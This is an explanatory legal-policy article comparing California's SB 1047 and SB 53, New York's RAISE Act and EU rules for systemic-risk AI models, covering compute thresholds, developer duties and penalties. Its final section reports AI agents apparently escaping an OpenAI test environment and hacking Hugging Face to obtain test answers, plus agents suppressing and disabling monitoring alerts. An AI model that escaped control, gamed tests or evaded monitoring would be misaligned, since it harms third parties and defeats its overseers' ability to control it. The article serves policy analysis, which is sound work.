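# Laws that regulate frontier AI models directly: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU rules for models with systemic risk

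## The four laws and the difference between regulating models and regulating uses

Frontier AI laws place legal duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models, regardless of how other people later use those models. Most earlier AI law deals with particular applications, such as hiring software or medical devices. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of what it calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

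### One model, three kinds of rule

Suppose a company trains a model that can draft letters, rank job applicants or help plan a cyberattack, but doesn't build it for any of these tasks in particular. A software firm buys access to the model and turns it into a recruitment tool, which an employer uses to fill vacancies. Someone else uses the model to write to the local council. A criminal tries to use it to break into a hospital's network.

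A use-based rule applies to the purpose an AI system serves. Here it would cover the ranking of applicants, because a bad ranking can keep someone from getting a job, and it would bind mainly the employer, perhaps along with the firm that sold the tool. It would not cover the letter. The cyberattack is also a use, but it is already a crime, and a further rule would bind an attacker who does not intend to obey it. Colorado's 2024 AI law, a well-known American example, covers AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, and applies to some developers as well as the businesses that deploy their systems.

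A model-based rule applies to a model because of its properties, usually the amount of computation used to train it. It binds the company that trained the model. The employer and the letter-writer have no duties under it, and the company's duties are the same whether its customers mostly write letters or malware. Such a rule can also apply before the model has any customers, when there are no uses for a use-based rule to regulate.

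An entity-based rule applies to a company because of characteristics such as its revenue or research spending, and covers its conduct as a whole. That could include how it secures its computers and how its staff use unreleased models. If the developer in the example trained a second model that fell just short of the computation threshold, an entity-based rule would still cover that model, though a model-based rule would miss it.

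Lawmakers mix these types. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act apply to companies that have trained a sufficiently large model, and reserve their heaviest duties for those with high revenue. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, goes further towards regulating the entity. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a "large" tier for developers with gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months, and a "very large" tier that raises those thresholds to $5 billion and $10 billion respectively. Even so, the bill covers a company only once it has trained, or started to train, a model above a computation threshold.

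### Foundation models, training compute and open weights

An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with the program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. A computer repeatedly runs the model on a huge body of text and other data, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers usually then shape the model's behavior with shorter rounds of training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples.

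A foundation model is a model with broad abilities rather than one skill. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe foundation models as general-purpose technologies that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can then support many applications. European law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models, though the California and New York statutes define the term more narrowly, using numerical thresholds.

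Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Researchers often estimate it as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just under the 10^26 operations at which the two state laws begin to apply, and nine times the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. However, it measures the resources used to train a model and is only a rough guide to the model's abilities or dangers.

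Who can control a model after release depends on whether the developer publishes its weights. Many companies keep the weights private and let customers use the model through an app or a paid connection, so the company can watch for abuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. People can run these models on their own machines and retrain them, including to remove their safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The frontier models that Bommasani and Singer's group listed in March 2025 included closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, and open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1.

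### How the four texts came about

The EU's AI Act began as a law about uses, and rules for models were added later. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by purpose, banning a few practices and setting strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Models with no particular purpose fitted badly into that scheme. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations, and in June 2023 the European Parliament called for separate duties on the providers of foundation models. France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn, preferring codes of conduct to binding rules. The compromise of December 2023 gave general-purpose models their own chapter, with extra duties for the providers of models that pose systemic risk.

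The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models, a late addition to the law, applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules, the centre of the original proposal, were due to start that same day. The EU postponed them in 2026 through the Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws, so much of the Act's use-based part does not yet apply.

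California had no use-based law to build on when it tried to regulate models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic misuse and to be able to shut a model down. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of how people deployed them. He also asked academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a working group on what the state should do instead.

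The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill and acknowledged that experts disagree about how likely the severe harms are. Their recommendations nevertheless gave Wiener much of the support he needed. They argued that policymakers should also draw evidence from modelling, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and the history of other industries, rather than wait for harm to occur. They summed up their approach as "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their safety practices, since they know most about their own systems. Outside evaluators, protected whistleblowers and reporting of harmful incidents would help the public check what the companies published. The group called thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advised the state to build in ways of revising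 them.

Senator Scott Wiener already had a smaller bill before the legislature. SB 53 protected whistleblowers at AI companies and set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, his press release of 9 July 2025, announced amendments that would also make the largest companies publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. He said the new duties would put into law what Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised voluntarily. That made the bill more modest than SB 1047, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It does not require outside audits, so California adopted the "trust" part of the working group's advice more fully than the "verify" part.

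New York's law started out stricter than SB 53 but ended up nearly the same. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after lawmakers had agreed to amend it the following year. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a comparison of the statutes by the law firm Cooley, the original act required annual independent audits and prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers removed both provisions and copied much of the replacement text, including the definition of catastrophic risk, from SB 53. New York kept some features of its own, including faster incident reporting and a dedicated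 office in the state's Department of Financial Services with broad power to write further rules.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | In force and enforceable | Act in force 1 August 2024; model duties applied from 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | Passed August 2024; vetoed 29 September 2024 |
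| California SB 53 | In force | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet in force | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; in force 1 January 2027 |

### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws by statute, but it has so far declined to do so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December lawmakers kept preemption out of the annual defense bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). President Donald Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. An order cannot repeal a state statute, but it can direct federal lawyers. This one led the Justice Department to set up a unit in January 2026 whose main job is to challenge state AI laws, according to Baker Botts'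 *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*. The administration's first target was a law that regulates uses of AI. In April the department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law, the only state law that the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The main proposals in the House would do the reverse. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have left state rules on use and deployment alone. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) instead says that the draft would "federalize"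 SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, because it would put comparable duties into federal law and let state attorneys general enforce them. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that states could then no longer go further than Congress. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out a drafting problem as well, which is that many state laws do not cleanly separate development from deployment. For instance, a rule on chatbots offered to the public would probably survive, but one that required a company to change how it trains the underlying model might not.

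The sponsors narrowed the preemption in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office gives no expiry date for the preemption and lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among its targets. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that Congress to want stricter regulation than Trump does.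 Trump can veto any bill it passes. For now, SB 53 remains in force, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January.

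## Which models and companies the laws cover

All four texts use training compute to define whom they cover, and each adds another test based on cost, revenue or a regulator's judgment.

### The tests in California and New York

SB 1047, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have covered any AI model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The cost was based on the average market price of cloud computing when training began. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. From 2027, a state agency could have changed both compute thresholds by regulation.

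The bill also made the original developer responsible for some risks from "covered model derivatives", such as unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Read literally, the definition excluded copies fine-tuned for $10 million or less, although cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), replaced the cost test with a revenue test. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) or other material modification. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. It is a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500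 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 excludes systems built for a single scientific purpose, however much compute they took, because a foundation model must be general in its training data, design and possible tasks.

The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was closer to SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made from them by knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Its duties applied to "large developers", meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models.

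The 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law*, replaced these tests with California's and dropped the distillation clause. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the change narrowed the group of developers with the heavier duties. A laboratory that spends $2 billion on training but sells almost nothing would no longer have those duties. Unlike SB 53, the amended act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

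### The EU's presumption and its exceptions

In the EU, a general-purpose model counts as a model with systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it is at least as capable as the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The 2026 amendments did not change that figure, as the current text in the European Commission's *Article 51* shows.

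A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be before training starts. Under *Article 52* of the AI Act, the provider may argue in the same notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the provider, which should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. The provider might show, for example, that its model is well behind the current leaders, since the standard for "most advanced" changes over time. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission holds that a dangerous model with good safeguards still has risks to manage. The duties apply while the Commission reviews the argument.

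The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters (weights), the quality or size of the training data, the compute used, and the model's kinds of input and output. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

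The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company doesn't know that figure and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

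### The harms each text is about

The compute lines select the models. Separate definitions set out which dangers the developers of those models must look for.

| Text | Term | Scale of harm | How the harm comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Critical harm | Mass casualties or, except in the case of weapons, at least $500 million in damage | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it; other harms of similar gravity |
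| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, from one incident | Expert-level help with one of the same weapons; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading the control of its developer or user |
| RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | As in SB 53, but a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage | As in SB 53 |
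| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No figure; a significant impact on the EU market | A model's wide reach, or its actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, where these can spread at scale |

The original RAISE Act also used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

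SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047 on cyberattacks. It counts an attack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it does not cover a criminal who directs a model step by step against a hospital network. SB 1047 would have included a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure, if the damage was large enough. Both exclude harm from information that people could get elsewhere. The EU definition of systemic risk is the broadest, and could include large-scale discrimination that causes no physical injury.

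### Worked examples

The first section estimated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, needs 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The EU presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, but the American texts do not cover it.

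Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above every law's compute threshold. Suppose two companies each train such a model, one with $300 million in annual revenue and the other with $5 billion. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, both are frontier developers, but only the second is a large frontier developer. The EU rules do not distinguish between them.

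Whether SB 1047 would have covered the model depends on the price of computing. A sample calculation in the Commission's guidelines assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that speed, training the model takes about 67 million chip-hours. This would cost about $135 million at $2 per chip-hour, and SB 1047 would have covered the model, but at $1.40 it would cost about $94 million and the model would have been exempt.

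The laws are harder to apply to modified models. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 operations to modify another developer's model, which took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Under SB 1047, the company is clearly a developer with duties of its own, because the modification exceeds 3 × 10^25 operations and costs about $56 million at $2 per chip-hour.

The answer under SB 53 is unclear. The modified model is a frontier model, because the law counts the computing power used for both the original training and the modification, a total of 3.5 × 10^26 operations. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass 10^26, and this company has used only half that amount, so it could have no duties. A regulator could argue that the definition of a developer refers back to the counting rule for models, which includes the original training. The reading that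 exempts the company fits the words better, since a different company did the original training. New York copied the wording, so its law is unclear in the same way.

In the EU, the result depends on whether the company knows or can estimate the original model's training compute. If it can, it does not become a provider, because its modification used a sixth of that compute and the limit is a third. If the original developer kept the figure secret and the company has no way to estimate it, the limit drops to 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The modification used fifteen times that much, so the company would become a provider.

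### Does compute measure danger?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that fixed thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She wrote that lawmakers had never justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over some other number, and that smaller models increasingly beat larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. This comparison is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it seems, because a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one. Her broader point holds, though, because better data and methods let developers build more capable models with the same compute.

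A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as training runs grow. When Hooker wrote, no deployed model exceeded 10^26 FLOP and only a handful exceeded 10^25. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. It had also found at least 201 at 10^23 FLOP, the threshold at which the Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. The thresholds cover fewer companies than models, because one developer may train several models.

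Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of the models released, together with an index of several risk measures. A percentile threshold would limit the number of covered models, but a developer could not be sure before training whether the law would cover its model, because that would depend on what its competitors released.

Distillation is a more direct way around the thresholds. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, uses DistilBERT as its main example. This small language model kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The Commission's guidelines allow providers to leave the teacher's training compute out of the distilled model's total. SB 53 has no rule on this. A company could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, distil it into one that takes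 5 × 10^25, and release only the smaller model, which would not itself be a frontier model. New York's original distillation clause would have covered that release if the company had spent over $100 million on training frontier models. It would not have covered a small company that distilled a competitor's model.

None of the laws counts the compute a model uses to answer questions. Developers now train models to work through a problem at length before answering, so a model can do better by using more compute on each question. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%, although o1's extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-4o's initial training. Access to tools such as a web browser can also improve a model without further training.

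A small specialised model, such as one trained only on genetic sequences, might help someone design a pathogen even if its training took a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. None of the four texts has a similar provision.

### Compute as a first filter

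Policy researchers Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk but defend it as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. Developers can estimate compute before training, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. Models trained with more compute also cost more, so the burden falls on companies that can afford it. Tests of a model's capabilities are a better indicator of danger, but nobody can run them before the model exists, so Heim and Koessler argue that they should come second and determine which precautions the developer must take.

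This answers much of Hooker's case, since a filter can catch some harmless models without doing much damage. It is less persuasive about dangerous models that the filter misses. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and leave these partly to other kinds of regulation. They also recommended counting only the compute used in a model's initial training, arguing that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. Reasoning training has since grown much faster than initial training, so California and the EU were right to count later training too.

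The EU can correct a compute threshold's misclassifications more easily than California can. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, exempt one above it, or change the threshold through secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### Regulating the company instead

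Policy analyst Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for entity-based rules in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in 2025. These rules would apply to large AI developers, selected by a measure such as spending on AI research and development. They argue that many of the risks come from how a developer behaves across all its work, which a rule tied to one model's training run addresses poorly.

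Their approach handles distillation and run-time reasoning well, because a covered company stays covered however it builds its models. It would also cover laboratories that spend heavily but sell little, which SB 53's revenue test leaves in the lower tier. But it doesn't cover a small company with a dangerous model, and cheaper computing and better methods will let such companies build more capable models. The California Legislature acknowledged this in SB 53's findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". New York copied much of the rest but omitted that finding.

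## What developers must do and how the laws are enforced

These laws impose three kinds of duty. A duty of care requires a developer to act safely, and sometimes to hold back a model it cannot make safe. A duty to disclose requires it to give certain information to the public or a regulator. A duty to keep promises requires it to follow safety rules it has written for itself. The duty of care is the hardest to enforce because a court or regulator must decide what safe conduct would have been. When a developer has made a promise, the court or regulator can compare its conduct with its written rules.

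| Text | Care | Disclosure | Keeping promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; ability to shut the model down; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Safety protocol and audit reports; incidents within 72 hours | Follow the protocol, with a yearly outside audit |
| SB 53 | None | Framework, reports at release, summaries of risk from internal use; incidents within 15 days | Follow the framework |
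| RAISE Act as amended | None | Much as in SB 53, but incidents within 72 hours | Follow the framework |
| EU AI Act | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure | Technical documents on request; serious incidents "without undue delay" | Follow a safety framework, for companies that signed the Code of Practice |

### Reasonable care under SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to protect it from theft and misuse, write a safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down promptly. The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, not open-weight models running on other people's machines. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent it. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained.

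Reasonable care is a standard from negligence law, where courts ask what a careful company would have done in the same position. Its meaning for frontier AI was unsettled, so judges would have had to define it case by case. The attorney general could have sued, and a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety would have carried a penalty of up to 10% of the price of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For the $135 million model in the previous section, the maximum would have been $13.5 million for a first violation and $40.5 million for a repeat.

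### Disclosure and promises under SB 53

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, rather than imposing a general duty of care. The framework explains how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, secures its weights and manages the risks of models that its own staff use. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the September 2025 text, the bill sets no particular standards for these documents. A company can therefore promise little and still comply, though the public can read what it promised.

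Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model that covers topics such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use. These summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

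Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office will give the governor and legislature an anonymized summary each year.

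The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large frontier developers, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk and not following the company's own framework. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties but do not face these penalties.

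A dispute has already arisen over OpenAI's framework of May 2026, which commits the company to placing each new model in a risk tier for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the models' safety documents did not mention the tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, and pointed to assessments under its older Preparedness Framework. That answer is weak on loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess that danger. OpenAI might still argue that it assigned tiers internally and never promised to publish them. If a court counted one violation per release, the maximum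 penalty would be $3 million.

### Who counts as a whistleblower

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to managers who can act on it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies and weakened other safeguards.

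The new whistleblower rules do not cover an engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else, or a contractor hired to test a model. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report suspected crimes or breaches of regulations. It is less useful to an employee who sees a serious risk that breaks no rule, which is common when the main AI law imposes no duty of care.

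### New York's office and penalties

The amended RAISE Act requires a similar framework and similar reports, but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours, as in California. The reports go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large frontier developers must also file a statement identifying their owners with the office and help pay the office's costs.

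The office's rule-making power may matter more than the shorter deadline. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have given California's attorney general a similar power to revise the law's definitions by regulation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but the final law dropped it.

Under the amended RAISE Act, New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act. The amended act has no whistleblower provisions of its own, so employees must rely on the state's general labor law.

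### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Of the laws now in force, only the EU's imposes a duty of care. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

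The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how a company can follow these broad instructions. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, a company writes a framework that sets in advance which levels of risk it will accept. It must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, the company sends the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. OpenAI's framework for SB 53 uses the same four categories, so California may be able to penalise OpenAI for breaking a commitment modelled on the Code.

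The Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the AI Office that it has another adequate way of doing so.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market, which no American regulator can do under the state laws. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $150 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

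### How the audit requirement ended up in Illinois

An outside auditor can check whether a company's disclosures are accurate and whether it keeps its promises. SB 1047 would have required an audit every year from 2026. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 also required audits, but only from 2030. The California State Assembly analysis of that draft shows that lawmakers were still adding requirements to the bill, such as making developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control.

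The legislature removed the audit requirement before it passed SB 53 in September. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Under the final text, a large developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it can comply by reporting that it used none.

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It resembles the California and New York laws but adds a yearly independent audit for the largest developers. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that California's legislature then passed two related bills in August, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 provides for voluntary outside verification. Under AB 1405, auditors would enroll with the state. Neither bill requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. The Illinois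 audits may provide the check that California left out, because a company is likely to use much the same framework in all three states.

### The Hugging Face attack under each text

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in what it believed was a closed environment. AI agents running on the models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, apparently to get the test answers. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. According to KQED, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

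The table counts each deadline from 21 July, the latest day OpenAI could have learned of its part in the attack. The real deadlines would have been earlier.

| Text | Was it reportable? | To whom | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Probably, had it become law | California attorney general | 24 July |
| SB 53 | No, according to the state; arguable on the text | Office of Emergency Services | 5 August |
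| RAISE Act as amended | Doubtful, and the act is not yet in force | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 24 July |
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably | AI Office | 26 July |

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Under that law, stolen model weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if the risk has materialised, and nobody reported harm at Hugging Face on the scale that the law defines as catastrophic.

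SB 53 has one other category, which requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so that exclusion may not apply, but a regulator would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than merely escaping its notice. After examining the California, New York and Illinois laws, the Institute for Law & AI concluded that the answer was "far from clear". A later disclosure fits the category better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

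The definition also fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. The California Legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that incident reports should keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Hundreds of agents attacking another company without their developer's knowledge is an emerging risk in the ordinary sense of the term.

Under SB 1047, reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was injured. New York's original RAISE Act had a similar definition, but the state dropped it when it copied the one in SB 53. Scott Wiener now thinks that settling for the narrower SB 53 was a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

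Wiener has a good case on reporting, but it is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Neither its duty to put safeguards in place before use nor its ban on using dangerous models applied to use "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of a model, and OpenAI was evaluating its models. California could have argued that the evaluation was not reasonable, or that OpenAI had failed to follow its safety protocol, but the bill's strictest rules mostly applied after testing.

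In Europe, OpenAI has signed the Code, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The AI Act defines a serious incident more narrowly, as one with consequences such as serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights. Information filed under Article 55 is confidential. OpenAI may also have breached its duty to reduce systemic risks, since the Code lists both cyberattacks and loss of control as such risks. Its best defence is that the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. That defence would be stronger for the unreleased model than for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had released in preview in June. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only after the attack, and no case has tested whether it could fine a company for earlier conduct.

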